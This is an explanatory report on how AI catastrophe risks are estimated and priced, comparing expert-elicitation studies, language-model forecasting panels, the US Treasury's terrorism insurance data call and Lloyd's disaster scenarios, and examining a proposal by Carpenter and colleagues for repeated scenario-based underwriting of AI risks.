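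*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), combines past cases with expert elicitation to model attacks by individuals and estimate the losses. If AI gave more science graduates certain dangerous skills, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, 14 times the survey's minimum death toll. Six specialists reviewed the report, but one person built the model, chose the probabilities and estimated the damage.

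### The MIT Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) was the largest of these exercises and produced the most alarming numbers. It surveyed 272 experts in three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. The researchers, mostly at MIT and the University of Queensland, took 24 categories of risk from an existing MIT catalogue. For each category they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

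The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 categories would each have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks. The table shows four of the categories they considered most severe. The last column assumes "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

| Category | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
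|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

With pragmatic measures, five categories stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. These harms differ greatly in size. If each life is valued at $13 million, a million deaths amount to a loss of $13 trillion, 130 times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million.

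This makes it almost impossible to convert the probabilities into an expected loss. A 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year. The expected annual loss is then $4.7 billion if the catastrophe is a $100 billion loss, but about $610 billion if it is a million deaths.

Lost pay alone might meet the study's financial threshold for catastrophe. A panellist quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site, pointed out that if 200 graphic designers each lost a year's pay of $50,000, the loss would exceed $1 million, enough for the study's "substantial" level of harm. By the same arithmetic, two million such workers would lose $100 billion, which would count as a catastrophe even if AI made everyone else richer.

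The scale also has a gap between "catastrophic" and the level below it, "severe", which covered losses from $100 million to $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues originally set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks were already causing more damage than that each year. The $50 billion cloud outage in scenario A therefore doesn't fit any level.

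The probabilities for each category can't be added to get the chance of at least one catastrophe. Eighteen risks at 10% each would total 180%, and a probability can't exceed 100%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. But they overlap, since an AI that helped someone build a bioweapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the overlap were complete, the combined chance would be only 21.5%, the same as for the most likely category in the table. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because they didn't ask about the combined chance and the outcomes are probably correlated.

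The averages may also reflect a worried minority, since a few high answers can pull up an arithmetic mean. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. They accept that people who volunteer for the survey may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own field.

These caveats are easy to lose in a press release. University of Queensland (2026) quoted a researcher who described the result as a 10% or greater chance of over a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or a worldwide collapse of democracy and civil rights. That follows the study's definition, but readers could easily miss the "or" and remember only the deaths. The paper describes its figures as a summary of expert beliefs and says that small changes to the scale could move a risk above or below 10%.

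### SaferAI's step-by-step models

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, divide an attack into steps and ask experts how likely each step is to succeed if the attackers have an AI model of a given ability. They measure ability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They then simulate the total loss.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this on the creation and use of malware, one step in a criminal attack on a large company. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and judged each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. They picked five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts assumed it was the hardest puzzle the attackers' AI could solve and estimated the chance that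 the malware step would succeed.

Forecasters in another study had put that chance at 25% without AI. The experts raised it to between 30% and 35% for the AI models of the time, and to between 40% and 65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question. The experts worked in two groups, whose estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points.

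*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, it estimates yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the earlier steps have worked.

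| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Chance of then spreading through it | 40% | 50% | 1.25 |
| Chance of then locking the files | 25% | 40% | 1.6 |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 |
| Expected annual loss | $25 million | about $104 million | 4.1 |

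No factor rises by more than 60%, but the expected annual loss quadruples. Errors in the factors multiply in the same way.

The experts gave a best guess and a range for each factor. The simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. It repeats this many times to build a distribution. Because each run uses only one expert's ranges, an expert who is pessimistic about every factor produces some very high losses, which would be rarer if the simulation mixed different experts' answers.

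SaferAI's researchers drew up the nine scenarios with help from four cybersecurity experts. They asked 43 experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. Those experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, which required up to 50 estimates from each of them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) says that a single risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts. A human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

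In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 increased the expected annual loss compared with a world without AI. Losses were higher still if AI could solve every task in the benchmarks. In the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large firms, AI seemed to lower the expected loss. In Claude's reasoning, the AI tools of the time would sometimes hinder these attackers. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those for a world without AI, which removed some of the largest losses and so lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

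They also favoured attacks that had often happened before. This gave them data to start from, but it means their models cover nothing like scenario B, the attack on several cloud providers.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates the damage from a larger kind of attack, self-spreading programs that destroy data. It combines a model with a small pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters. When respondents assumed that AI had given a quarter of moderately skilled attackers the most difficult skill involved, their median estimate of the chance of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The expected annual loss rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. This kind of attack also has precedents, in WannaCry and NotPetya.

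### Can AI systems replace the experts?

Each scenario takes a month of expert time, which makes it very hard to price hundreds of them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, adds that few people know both AI development and a particular field of risk well. The participants suggested using general forecasters as a partial substitute for specialists, and language models as a replacement or supplement.

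SaferAI compared Claude's estimates with those of its nine human experts on the small-firm ransomware scenario. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and in some comparisons the humans' estimate of how much AI increased the total risk was more than ten times Claude's.

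The tail of the humans' loss distribution also grew heavier as the AI in the question became more capable. Claude's showed no clear pattern, which is a serious weakness for estimating catastrophes.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested language models more thoroughly. (Fritz also worked on SaferAI's cyber report.) They started with a question whose answers were known, asking panels of five imaginary experts to predict an AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark from the scores of other systems. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average score. However, the panels' ranges were too narrow, containing the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

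They then repeated SaferAI's two studies. In the pilot, GPT-5.1's answers differed from those of one human group by 5 points on average, much less than the two human groups differed from each other. In the ransomware study, the language models again came close to the humans on probabilities but not on the number of attackers or attempts.

Their estimates of ransom payments were also too low at first, because the question was ambiguous. The instructions said that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment, but most of the imaginary experts started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, which is the average across all victims. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median. Researchers who find a mistake like this can easily rerun a panel of language models, but a human panel might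 no longer be available.

Five experts simulated by a language model provide less independent evidence than five real ones. Estimates from different characters played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points in the first round, and by 0.5 points after the characters saw a summary of each other's answers. When different models played the same character, the estimates differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. An organiser who wants independent opinions should therefore use several models, and shouldn't treat agreement between characters as a sign of certainty.

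Researchers also test AI systems against human forecasters. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus, in which AI systems compete on about 300 questions. The organisers then combine the best systems and compare them with about ten expert forecasters on about 100 questions. In 2026, Lorenz and Fritz wrote that language models were approaching the accuracy of human crowds on questions that have since been settled, but they cited research from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since.

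An AI model's skill on settled questions, like a human expert's, may not carry over to an unprecedented catastrophe. There is also a conflict of interest if a regulator relies on a model to judge risks created by the model's developer.

### Who wrote, who judged and who priced

| Exercise | Scenario author | Who assigned the probabilities | Who estimated the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Organisers wrote 59 questions | Superforecasters and experts | Nobody; organisers set a minimum number of deaths |
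| Epidemic study, 2025 | Organisers | Experts and superforecasters | Nobody; organisers set a minimum number of deaths |
| Slow and rapid progress, 2026 | Organisers | Experts, superforecasters and the public | The panel, in dollars, for reported cybercrime only |
| MIT Delphi study, 2025–26 | Researchers, using an existing list of risks | 272 experts | The same experts, by choosing from five levels of harm |
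| SaferAI pilot, 2025 | Researchers, with advice from experts | Forecasters without AI, a small expert panel with AI | Nobody |
| SaferAI cyber models, 2025 | Researchers and four experts | Researchers without AI; nine experts or a language model with AI | The same people and model, in dollars |
| GovAI worm study | Researchers | Experts and forecasters | The same panel, in dollars |
| GovAI bioterrorism report | One author | The author, drawing on expert elicitation | The author, in deaths and dollars |

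The table suggests that organisers usually write the scenarios and panels usually judge the probabilities. However, what the organisers write is often barely a scenario. In the tournament and the MIT study, experts received only a one-line outcome or a broad category. SaferAI's scenarios are much more detailed, and its researchers work closely with the estimators, as Touzet and colleagues recommend.

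Half of the exercises in the table estimated losses in dollars, and the MIT study used dollar ranges for one of its kinds of harm. But most of the dollar estimates are for harms with precedents, such as ransomware and computer worms. Panels have given only probabilities for the death of a tenth of humanity.

None of the eight exercises had a separate group estimate the losses. The cybersecurity experts who judged whether a ransomware attack would succeed also estimated its cost, although an insurer that pays ransomware claims would probably know more about the cost.

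## How does the US terrorism insurance programme divide the work?

Every year since 2017, the US Treasury has written a terrorism scenario and asked insurers to estimate their losses from it. Carpenter and colleagues want to adapt this arrangement for AI.

### The programme

The September 11 attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office in its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, paid about two-thirds of that. Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. In 2002 Congress created the programme, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover with many kinds of commercial policy and has the government pay part of very large losses.

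The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies the attack as terrorism and the industry's insured losses for the year exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible, which is 20% of its previous year's premiums for the kinds of insurance the programme covers. The government then pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and a $500 million loss would pay its $200 million deductible and 20% of the remaining $300 million, a total of $260 million. The government would pay the other $240 million. Neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles pay for losses beyond $100 billion a year.

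The government charges no premium for this protection. It recovers its money after an attack by adding surcharges to commercial policies. It can therefore run the programme without knowing how likely an attack is, unlike a private insurer, which has to set its price beforehand.

### The yearly data call

The law requires the Treasury to collect data from insurers each year. The U.S. Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026), published on 25 March, gave them until 15 May to respond and allowed no extensions. Three groups had to answer the scenario question: large domestic insurers, foreign insurers that sell specialised cover in the United States, and captive insurers, which companies set up to insure themselves. Small insurers did not have to answer it.

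Insurers send their answers to Insurance Services Office, an outside data aggregator owned by the catastrophe modeller Verisk. The aggregator gives the Treasury totals or anonymous figures. This protects commercial secrets but makes it harder for the officials who wrote the scenario to question an insurer about an odd answer. The Treasury held training sessions for insurers in early April, and both its staff and the aggregator take questions.

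### The 2026 scenario

The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* describes a scenario in which terrorists seize a cargo plane and blow it up over a cluster of data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. At the same moment, malware they planted earlier helps disable a large cloud provider throughout the United States. Insurers must treat the two attacks as a single event.

Each insurer reports its total projected loss and divides it into six amounts. The table continues the example of the insurer with a $200 million deductible. Its customers now bear $60 million of the damage themselves, and it has bought some private reinsurance.

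| Amount to report | Invented insurer |
|---|---|
| Losses that policyholders bear under their own deductibles | $60 million |
| The insurer's net loss within its programme deductible | $150 million |
| Private reinsurance within that deductible | $50 million |
| The insurer's claim on the government | $240 million |
| The insurer's net share of losses above its deductible | $45 million |
| Private reinsurance of that share | $15 million |
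| Total projected loss | $560 million |

Insurers fill in one column for property and workers' compensation policies, another for cyber policies and a third for everything combined. The U.S. Treasury's *2026 TRIP Data Call Instructions* require the six amounts in each column to add up to the total.

The Treasury doesn't ask for a probability in the scenario question, so even perfect answers wouldn't be enough to calculate an expected annual loss.

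### How much of the loss does the scenario fix?

The Treasury also sets many of the numbers that determine the loss:

| Part of the loss | What insurers must assume |
|---|---|
| Property within 100 metres | 100% damage |
| Property 100 to 300 metres away | 50% damage |
| Property 300 to 500 metres away | 25% damage |
| Workers in the area | 40% killed |
| Cloud services | One quarter back after 18 hours, another after 36, another after 72 and the last after 168 |

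An insurer covering $100 million of property in each of the three zones would therefore start with a loss of $175 million, then adjust it for fire damage and policy terms. The insurer does not have to estimate for itself how much the explosion would damage a building.

The restoration times matter more, because most of the insured loss comes from the cloud outage. If each quarter of the services supports a quarter of an insurer's customers, the average customer loses service for (18 + 36 + 72 + 168)/4 = 73.5 hours. With the 12-hour waiting period common in cyber policies, insurers would pay for 61.5 of those hours. If the Treasury had given the last quarter two weeks instead of one, the average would have been 115.5 hours and insurers would have paid for 103.5. The insured loss would have been 68% higher, assuming a constant hourly cost.

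The scenario author also settles most of the legal questions. In the scenario, the government quickly certifies the attack as terrorism, and exclusions for damage to critical infrastructure don't apply. Insurers leave ransom payments, regulatory fines and most legal liability out of their loss estimates. The Federal Insurance Office says insurers can't reasonably project how people would sue over an attack by a third party, but it cites an estimate that liability claims made up 12% of the losses from September 11.

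Insurers still have to work out which customers are near the explosion, which depend on the cloud provider, which have independent backups, and what their own policies and reinsurance would pay. The Treasury couldn't easily estimate these things because they depend on the details of each insurer's contracts, so it makes sense to leave them to insurers. But the Treasury has written part of the loss estimate as well as the scenario. Insurers that disagree with its assumptions can't submit a different figure, so their answers can't show how uncertain those assumptions are.

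The Treasury's detailed instructions are still ambiguous about injuries. After assuming that 40% of workers die, insurers apply three injury rates to "any other workers" in the area: 5% permanently and totally disabled, 20% permanently and partially disabled, and 35% temporarily disabled. These rates and the 40% killed add up to 100%, so the Treasury probably meant shares of all workers. An insurer covering 1,000 people would then count 400 deaths and 600 injuries. If it applied the injury rates only to the 600 survivors, it would count 360 injuries and 240 people unharmed.

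### What the insurers reported

The Federal Insurance Office published the combined results in June 2026. They exclude the losses that policyholders would bear themselves.

| Insurers | Share of programme premiums | Property and workers' compensation loss | Cyber loss | Combined loss | Share of combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large domestic | 78% | $0.72 billion | $3.51 billion | $4.23 billion | 29% |
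| Foreign | 6% | $0.83 billion | $4.72 billion | $5.63 billion | 39% |
| Captive | 5% | $0.04 billion | $4.68 billion | $4.72 billion | 32% |
| Small | 11% | not asked | not asked | not asked | not asked |
| Total | 100% | $1.59 billion | $12.90 billion | $14.58 billion | 100% |

The government would pay about $4.8 billion of this and later recover 140% of that amount, or about $6.8 billion, through surcharges. The previous year's data call used a scenario of an attack in Newark, New Jersey, with insured losses of only $1.5 billion.

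Foreign and captive insurers collect 11% of the premiums but would bear 71% of the losses. The large domestic insurers collect much of their premium for coverage that a cloud outage would hardly affect, such as workers' compensation, while captives often belong to large companies that may depend heavily on the cloud. Asking insurers to examine their own policies seems to have given the Treasury information about losses that it couldn't have obtained from premiums.

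The cyber total isn't a good estimate of the loss from one provider's failure, because the Treasury told each insurer to choose whichever large cloud provider would cause it the biggest loss. Suppose one insurer would lose $300 million if provider X failed and $100 million if provider Y failed, and a second insurer would lose the reverse. Each reports $300 million, for a total of $600 million, but the failure of either provider alone would cost them $400 million. If different insurers chose different providers, $12.9 billion is too high for any single failure. The Treasury could avoid this by naming a provider or by asking for a separate figure for each of the largest ones.

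The combined loss is about $90 million more than the sum of the property and cyber columns, and most of the difference comes from the foreign insurers. Treating the attacks as one event changes who pays, because each insurer then has only one deductible, but it shouldn't change the total. The instructions require the amounts within each column to add up, but don't require insurers to check that the first two columns add up to the third.

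### How good are the answers?

The Treasury measures response rates for the whole data call by premium. In 2026, insurers with at least 99.7% of the large domestic insurers' premiums responded. The rate for small insurers was at least 74.1%, down from 86.4% the year before, but the drop doesn't affect the scenario results. The Treasury estimates a response rate of 85% to 95% for foreign insurers. It can't calculate a rate for captives because they typically don't publish the necessary information, but after consulting state regulators and brokers, it believes that a "significant majority" of the captives that sell terrorism cover responded.

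The Federal Insurance Office checked the data by comparing the premiums that domestic insurers reported to the Treasury with those they reported to state regulators, and found them consistent. This is evidence that insurers fill in the form carefully, but the check did not cover their projected losses, which they have to estimate. It also left out foreign and captive insurers, which account for 71% of the projected loss.

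Nobody can check the loss estimates against an outcome unless something like the Ashburn attack happens. The law requires insurers to answer, but the instructions let those that don't normally run such scenarios base their estimates on the Treasury's assumptions. An insurer gains nothing by making a good estimate, except that one facing a large loss might learn something it wants to know. An insurer that would lose very little in the scenario may not care much about the answer.

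### A cyber model with frequencies

The Federal Insurance Office also ran three cyberattack scenarios through a commercial risk model, which does supply frequencies. The office used responses to an earlier data call to build imaginary sets of policies resembling those of real insurers. The model simulated each attack 10,000 times.

| Attack | Insurers represented | Average annual loss | Loss at a shorter return period | Loss at a 1,000-year return period |
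|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware spread through an email provider | 23 small | $20.5 million | $51.6 million (20 years) | over $1.7 billion |
| Mass cancellation of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity | 13 large | $117.8 million | $1.6 billion (50 years) | $13.9 billion |
| Self-spreading ransomware that exploits a flaw in a computer operating system | 61 of all sizes | $238.9 million | $3.3 billion (100 years) | $49.2 billion |

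The third attack has the heaviest tail. It causes no loss at the 20-year or 50-year return period, but its 1,000-year loss is $49.2 billion, almost 12 times the yearly cyber premiums of the insurers represented. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing at least that much adds at least $49.2 million to the average annual loss, so at least a fifth of the average comes from events that rare.

Unlike the answers to the Ashburn scenario, these figures include both frequency and severity. The model's makers estimated the frequencies, rather than the Treasury or the insurers, and the Federal Insurance Office describes the simulations without explaining how the makers reached those estimates. The figures assume that the government would certify the attacks as terrorism, and they leave out policy exclusions. The real chance that a cyberattack leads to payments under the programme is therefore lower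 than the return periods suggest.

### Lloyd's realistic disaster scenarios

Lloyd's of London uses a similar system to limit how much its members can lose. Lloyd's consists of syndicates, groups of investors that each sell their own insurance. Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* contains three sets of scenarios, including a compulsory set for which every syndicate estimates its losses. The compulsory scenarios include hurricanes, earthquakes, terrorism and cyberattacks. Another set covers more specialised events, such as a collision between aircraft, and syndicates report those only if the loss would exceed a threshold.

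Each syndicate writes the remaining two scenarios itself, choosing events that could cause it large losses and that Lloyd's scenarios omit. This lets the estimators fill gaps in the list. The Treasury gives insurers a more limited choice. In another part of the data call, it specifies a truck bomb and each insurer picks the location where the bomb would cost it most.

Lloyd's attaches consequences to the answers. Under Lloyd's *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2026), a syndicate's loss in a scenario can't exceed 80% of its required capital plus expected profit before reinsurance, or 30% after it. If capital and profit come to $100 million, the limits are $80 million and $30 million. They don't depend on how likely the scenario is. (For syndicates with their own risk models, the limits don't apply to the two scenarios they write themselves.)

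Lloyd's collects loss estimates on current policies twice a year, so it should soon notice if a syndicate becomes too exposed. But the limits also give syndicates a motive to report low figures, since a lower estimate lets them sell more insurance before they reach the limits. Insurers answering the Treasury have less reason to understate their losses, but also less reason to estimate them carefully.

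Syndicates also report probabilities, but for broad groups of catastrophes rather than for each scenario. Each syndicate uses its own models to estimate the loss it expects to reach or exceed once in 200 years, with one estimate for all natural catastrophes together and another for all other catastrophes. Lloyd's can use these figures to judge whether a syndicate has enough capital, but not to tell how likely the syndicate thinks a cloud outage is.

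Under another rule, for syndicates with their own models, the 1-in-500-year loss from all claims, after reinsurance, can't be more than 135% of the 1-in-200-year loss. With a Pareto tail, the ratio of the two losses is (500/200)^(1/α), so the rule requires a tail index α of about 3 or more. The index of 1.1 used earlier for AI losses means a much heavier tail, and the ratio would be 230%. A syndicate facing losses like that would need policy limits or reinsurance to cut off the tail, which would pass the largest losses to its customers or to other insurers.

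One firm contributes to both the scenarios and the loss estimates for some of Lloyd's cyber scenarios. CyberCube designed three of them with Lloyd's underwriters and the insurance broker Guy Carpenter: a cloud outage, a power failure and a major malware attack. Syndicates can also use CyberCube's software to calculate their losses. If the firm has misunderstood how a cloud outage spreads, the same mistake could affect both the scenario and many syndicates' estimates. Lloyd's was revising its cyber scenarios in 2026, according to the Lloyd's Market Association's *EMWG* page, and kept the existing ones in use meanwhile.

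### Where terrorism models get their frequencies

After the September 11 attacks, catastrophe modellers built terrorism models for insurers. The United States had experienced too few large attacks to estimate their frequency from records, so the modellers asked experts. AIR Worldwide, which later worked on *Cloud Down*, used a Delphi panel that included former FBI, CIA and Defense Department specialists. The panel judged how often attacks would happen, what weapons the attackers would use and what kinds of target they would choose. The modellers then distributed the attacks across a database of possible targets and calculated the damage from each.

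The division of work is the opposite of that in the Treasury's data call. The modelling firm builds the catalogue of attacks and estimates the losses, while outside experts supply the attack frequencies, which the Treasury never asks for.

Suppose a panel expects one major attack on the United States every ten years and thinks 5% of such attacks would resemble the Ashburn scenario. The scenario's annual frequency is then 0.1 × 0.05, or 1 in 200, and the expected annual loss from a $14.6 billion event is $73 million. A second panel expects a major attack every 50 years and thinks 1% would resemble the scenario. Its annual frequency is 1 in 5,000, and the expected annual loss is $2.9 million. The two estimates differ by a factor of 25, although both use the same answers from insurers.

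### Attackers who change their plans

A terrorist, unlike a hurricane, can choose another target. In 2008 the US National Research Council, which advised the government on science, based its main criticism in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* on this difference. The department had assessed 28 disease agents using an event tree, a branching diagram of the steps in an attack with a probability on each branch. Experts had assigned probabilities to the terrorists' decisions, such as which agent to use, in the same way as to events outside anyone's control.

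The council objected that terrorists make these decisions in response to a country's defences, so the probabilities of the decisions change when the defences do. It favoured models in which the attacker looks at the defences and picks the best remaining option. It recommended that the government not base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the faults in it.

For example, suppose attackers will strike one of two cloud providers. Experts give a 60% chance that they choose provider A, where the loss would be $50 billion, and a 40% chance that they choose provider B, where it would be $40 billion. Provider A then improves its backups, which cuts its potential loss to $5 billion.

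| | Average loss per attack | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement: 0.6 × $50 billion + 0.4 × $40 billion | $46 billion | – |
| After it, with the same probabilities: 0.6 × $5 billion + 0.4 × $40 billion | $19 billion | 59% |
| After it, if attackers always choose B | $40 billion | 13% |

A government that used fixed probabilities would greatly overestimate the benefit of provider A's backups. The mistake matters less to an insurer setting next year's premium, if defences change little before then and the experts accounted for existing ones. The organiser can also ask the panel again each year, or ask it how the attackers would respond to a particular defence.

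Risk Management Solutions, a modelling firm now owned by Moody's, dealt with part of the problem by combining expert judgement with game theory, the study of how opponents respond to each other's choices. In its model, attackers prefer prominent targets but avoid well-guarded ones, so better security at one site moves some of the risk to others. Experts still have to judge what attackers want, what they know about the defences and how often they will try. Game theory helps to estimate how attacks are distributed among targets, but it helps much less with their overall frequency, and every expected loss is proportional to that frequency.

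## How would the same division of work apply to AI?

The terrorism data call collects loss estimates for one scenario a year, without probabilities. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose a version for AI in which underwriters would also estimate how often each scenario would happen. The exercise would run repeatedly and cover several kinds of catastrophe in parallel.

### One round of the process

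An agency runs the process. It could be a government body, a non-profit or an insurer. Each round has the same steps:

1. The agency writes one detailed narrative of an AI catastrophe.
2. It sends the text to a group of underwriters, who estimate the event's frequency and severity.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real catastrophes and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into a running total.
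5. It publishes the narrative and the new figures, then starts on another narrative.

With the invented figures used earlier, an agency that had assessed only scenario A would publish an expected annual loss of $0.5 billion. After assessing scenario B as well, it would publish $2.5 billion, even though AI had become no more dangerous. Readers would therefore have to check whether a higher total reflected a longer list of scenarios or a greater risk.

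The model uses the three classes of event described earlier: observed, imagined and unimagined. Carpenter and colleagues call the last class *solus Deus scit*, Latin for "God alone knows". A round of speculation moves an event from the unimagined class to the imagined one, and if the event then happens, it becomes observed. Events never move back, because the model assumes that nobody forgets a scenario or loses the details. If every event has some chance of happening, they will all happen eventually, but waiting for them may take far too long, and people would learn of each catastrophe by suffering it.

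The running total covers only events that have been observed or imagined. Nobody can say how much risk remains unimagined, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that an analyst who has worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate it. The process also deals only with sudden losses, not harm that builds up gradually.

### What a narrative has to contain

The narrative is a chain of events linked by actions. It names the actors (people, machines or nature) and gives the context of each event. It can't loop back on itself or skip a relevant step. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and spreads it in twenty New York subway cars, which carry 5,000 people before the system shuts down.

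A narrative is more useful if it includes a step where somebody could have prevented the loss. In the cloud attack, that might be when the criminals take over the update system. If the provider required a second engineer to approve every update from a separate machine, the attack might fail there. The underwriters could price the scenario with and without this safeguard. If it cut the yearly chance of scenario A from 1 in 100 to 1 in 400, the expected annual loss would fall from $500 million to $125 million, so the safeguard would be worth up to $375 million a year.

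It is harder to decide how specific the story should be. The paper opens with a scenario from an earlier terrorism data call, in which a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11:00 on a Tuesday. An insurer needs the location to work out which of its policies would pay. But the chance of an attack at exactly that corner and time is practically zero, so an underwriter who is asked for a frequency has to know which details are only illustrative. If 50 cities were equally likely targets and the yearly chance of such a bomb in any of them was 1 in 1,000, the chance for Atlanta alone would be 1 in 50,000. Two underwriters who agreed about the risk of terrorism could therefore give answers that differ by a factor of 50, if one estimated the chance for all the cities and the other for Atlanta alone.

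Carpenter and colleagues ask which details are enough to estimate severity and frequency, but they don't answer. The Treasury has never had to answer this question, because it asks only for the loss.

### The model

The formula for the expected annual loss is the one used earlier, with λ for a scenario's yearly frequency and ξ (xi) for its average loss:

expected annual loss = Σ λ × ξ

Both numbers come from records for observed events and from the underwriters for imagined ones. Three recorded events in 30 years, for example, give a λ of 0.1 per year.

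The model also describes how much losses vary from year to year. If events arrive at random at a steady rate, the variance of the yearly loss is:

variance = λ × (σ² + ξ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the loss from a single event. The table applies both formulas to scenario B and to an invented attack on a power grid.

| Imagined risk | Chance per year | Average loss, ξ | Standard deviation of the loss, σ | Expected annual loss | Standard deviation of the yearly loss |
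|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario B | 1 in 1,000 | $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $2 billion | $71 billion |
| Grid attack | 1 in 100 | $200 billion | $100 billion | $2 billion | $22 billion |
| Both, if independent | – | – | – | $4 billion | $74 billion |

The two risks have the same expected loss, but scenario B accounts for most of the variation.

Equation 12 in the paper omits the square on ξ. This must be a misprint, because without the square the equation adds dollars to squared dollars. For scenario B, the printed equation gives a standard deviation of $32 billion if the analyst works in billions and $55 billion if they work in trillions. Later equations in the paper include the square, as do the formulas that Carpenter and colleagues cite from *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022).

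Awiszus and colleagues also warn that frequency and severity may not be independent. They cite research on hacking that found the two tend to rise together, and they expect firms with weak defences to suffer both more attacks and worse ones. Suppose AI gives attackers the advantage in half of all years. In those years the chance of an attack is 10% and the loss is $100 billion, and in the other years they are 2% and $20 billion. The expected annual loss is $5.2 billion, but an underwriter who multiplied the average chance, 6%, by the average of the two losses, $60 billion, would get only $3.6 billion.

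Before publishing a total, an agency would also have to decide how to combine several narratives about the same category of risk. If scenarios A and B are different events, their expected losses add up to $2.5 billion. If they are two attempts to describe the same risk, the agency should average them, which gives $1.25 billion. Carpenter and colleagues leave this unclear, because for a single category they sum over the rounds in one formula and divide by the number of rounds in the next.

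### What an analyst misses by not speculating

Carpenter and colleagues compare the process with the work of an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically and notices only a share, π, of the imagined risks. This analyst misses 1 − π of their expected loss. If π is 0.2, the analyst misses $3.2 billion of the $4 billion in the table.

The analyst misses the same share of the variance. (This share is 1 − π in Lemma 2, the formal result. One passage in the paper gives it as π, which would mean that noticing more risks made the error larger.) The standard deviation falls by less, from $74 billion to $33 billion, because it is the square root of the variance.

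Because people may get better at noticing risks even without a formal process, the paper lets π rise over time towards a maximum. If π starts at 0.2 and approaches 0.6, it might reach 0.55 by the fifth round, and the amount the analyst misses would fall from $3.2 billion to $1.8 billion. Speculation helps most in the early rounds, and helps more if other analysts start from a low level, learn slowly or have a low maximum. The printed formula for π doesn't start at the stated initial value, but correcting it gives these results. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that, without an institution devoted to speculation, even a modest value of π may be too optimistic.

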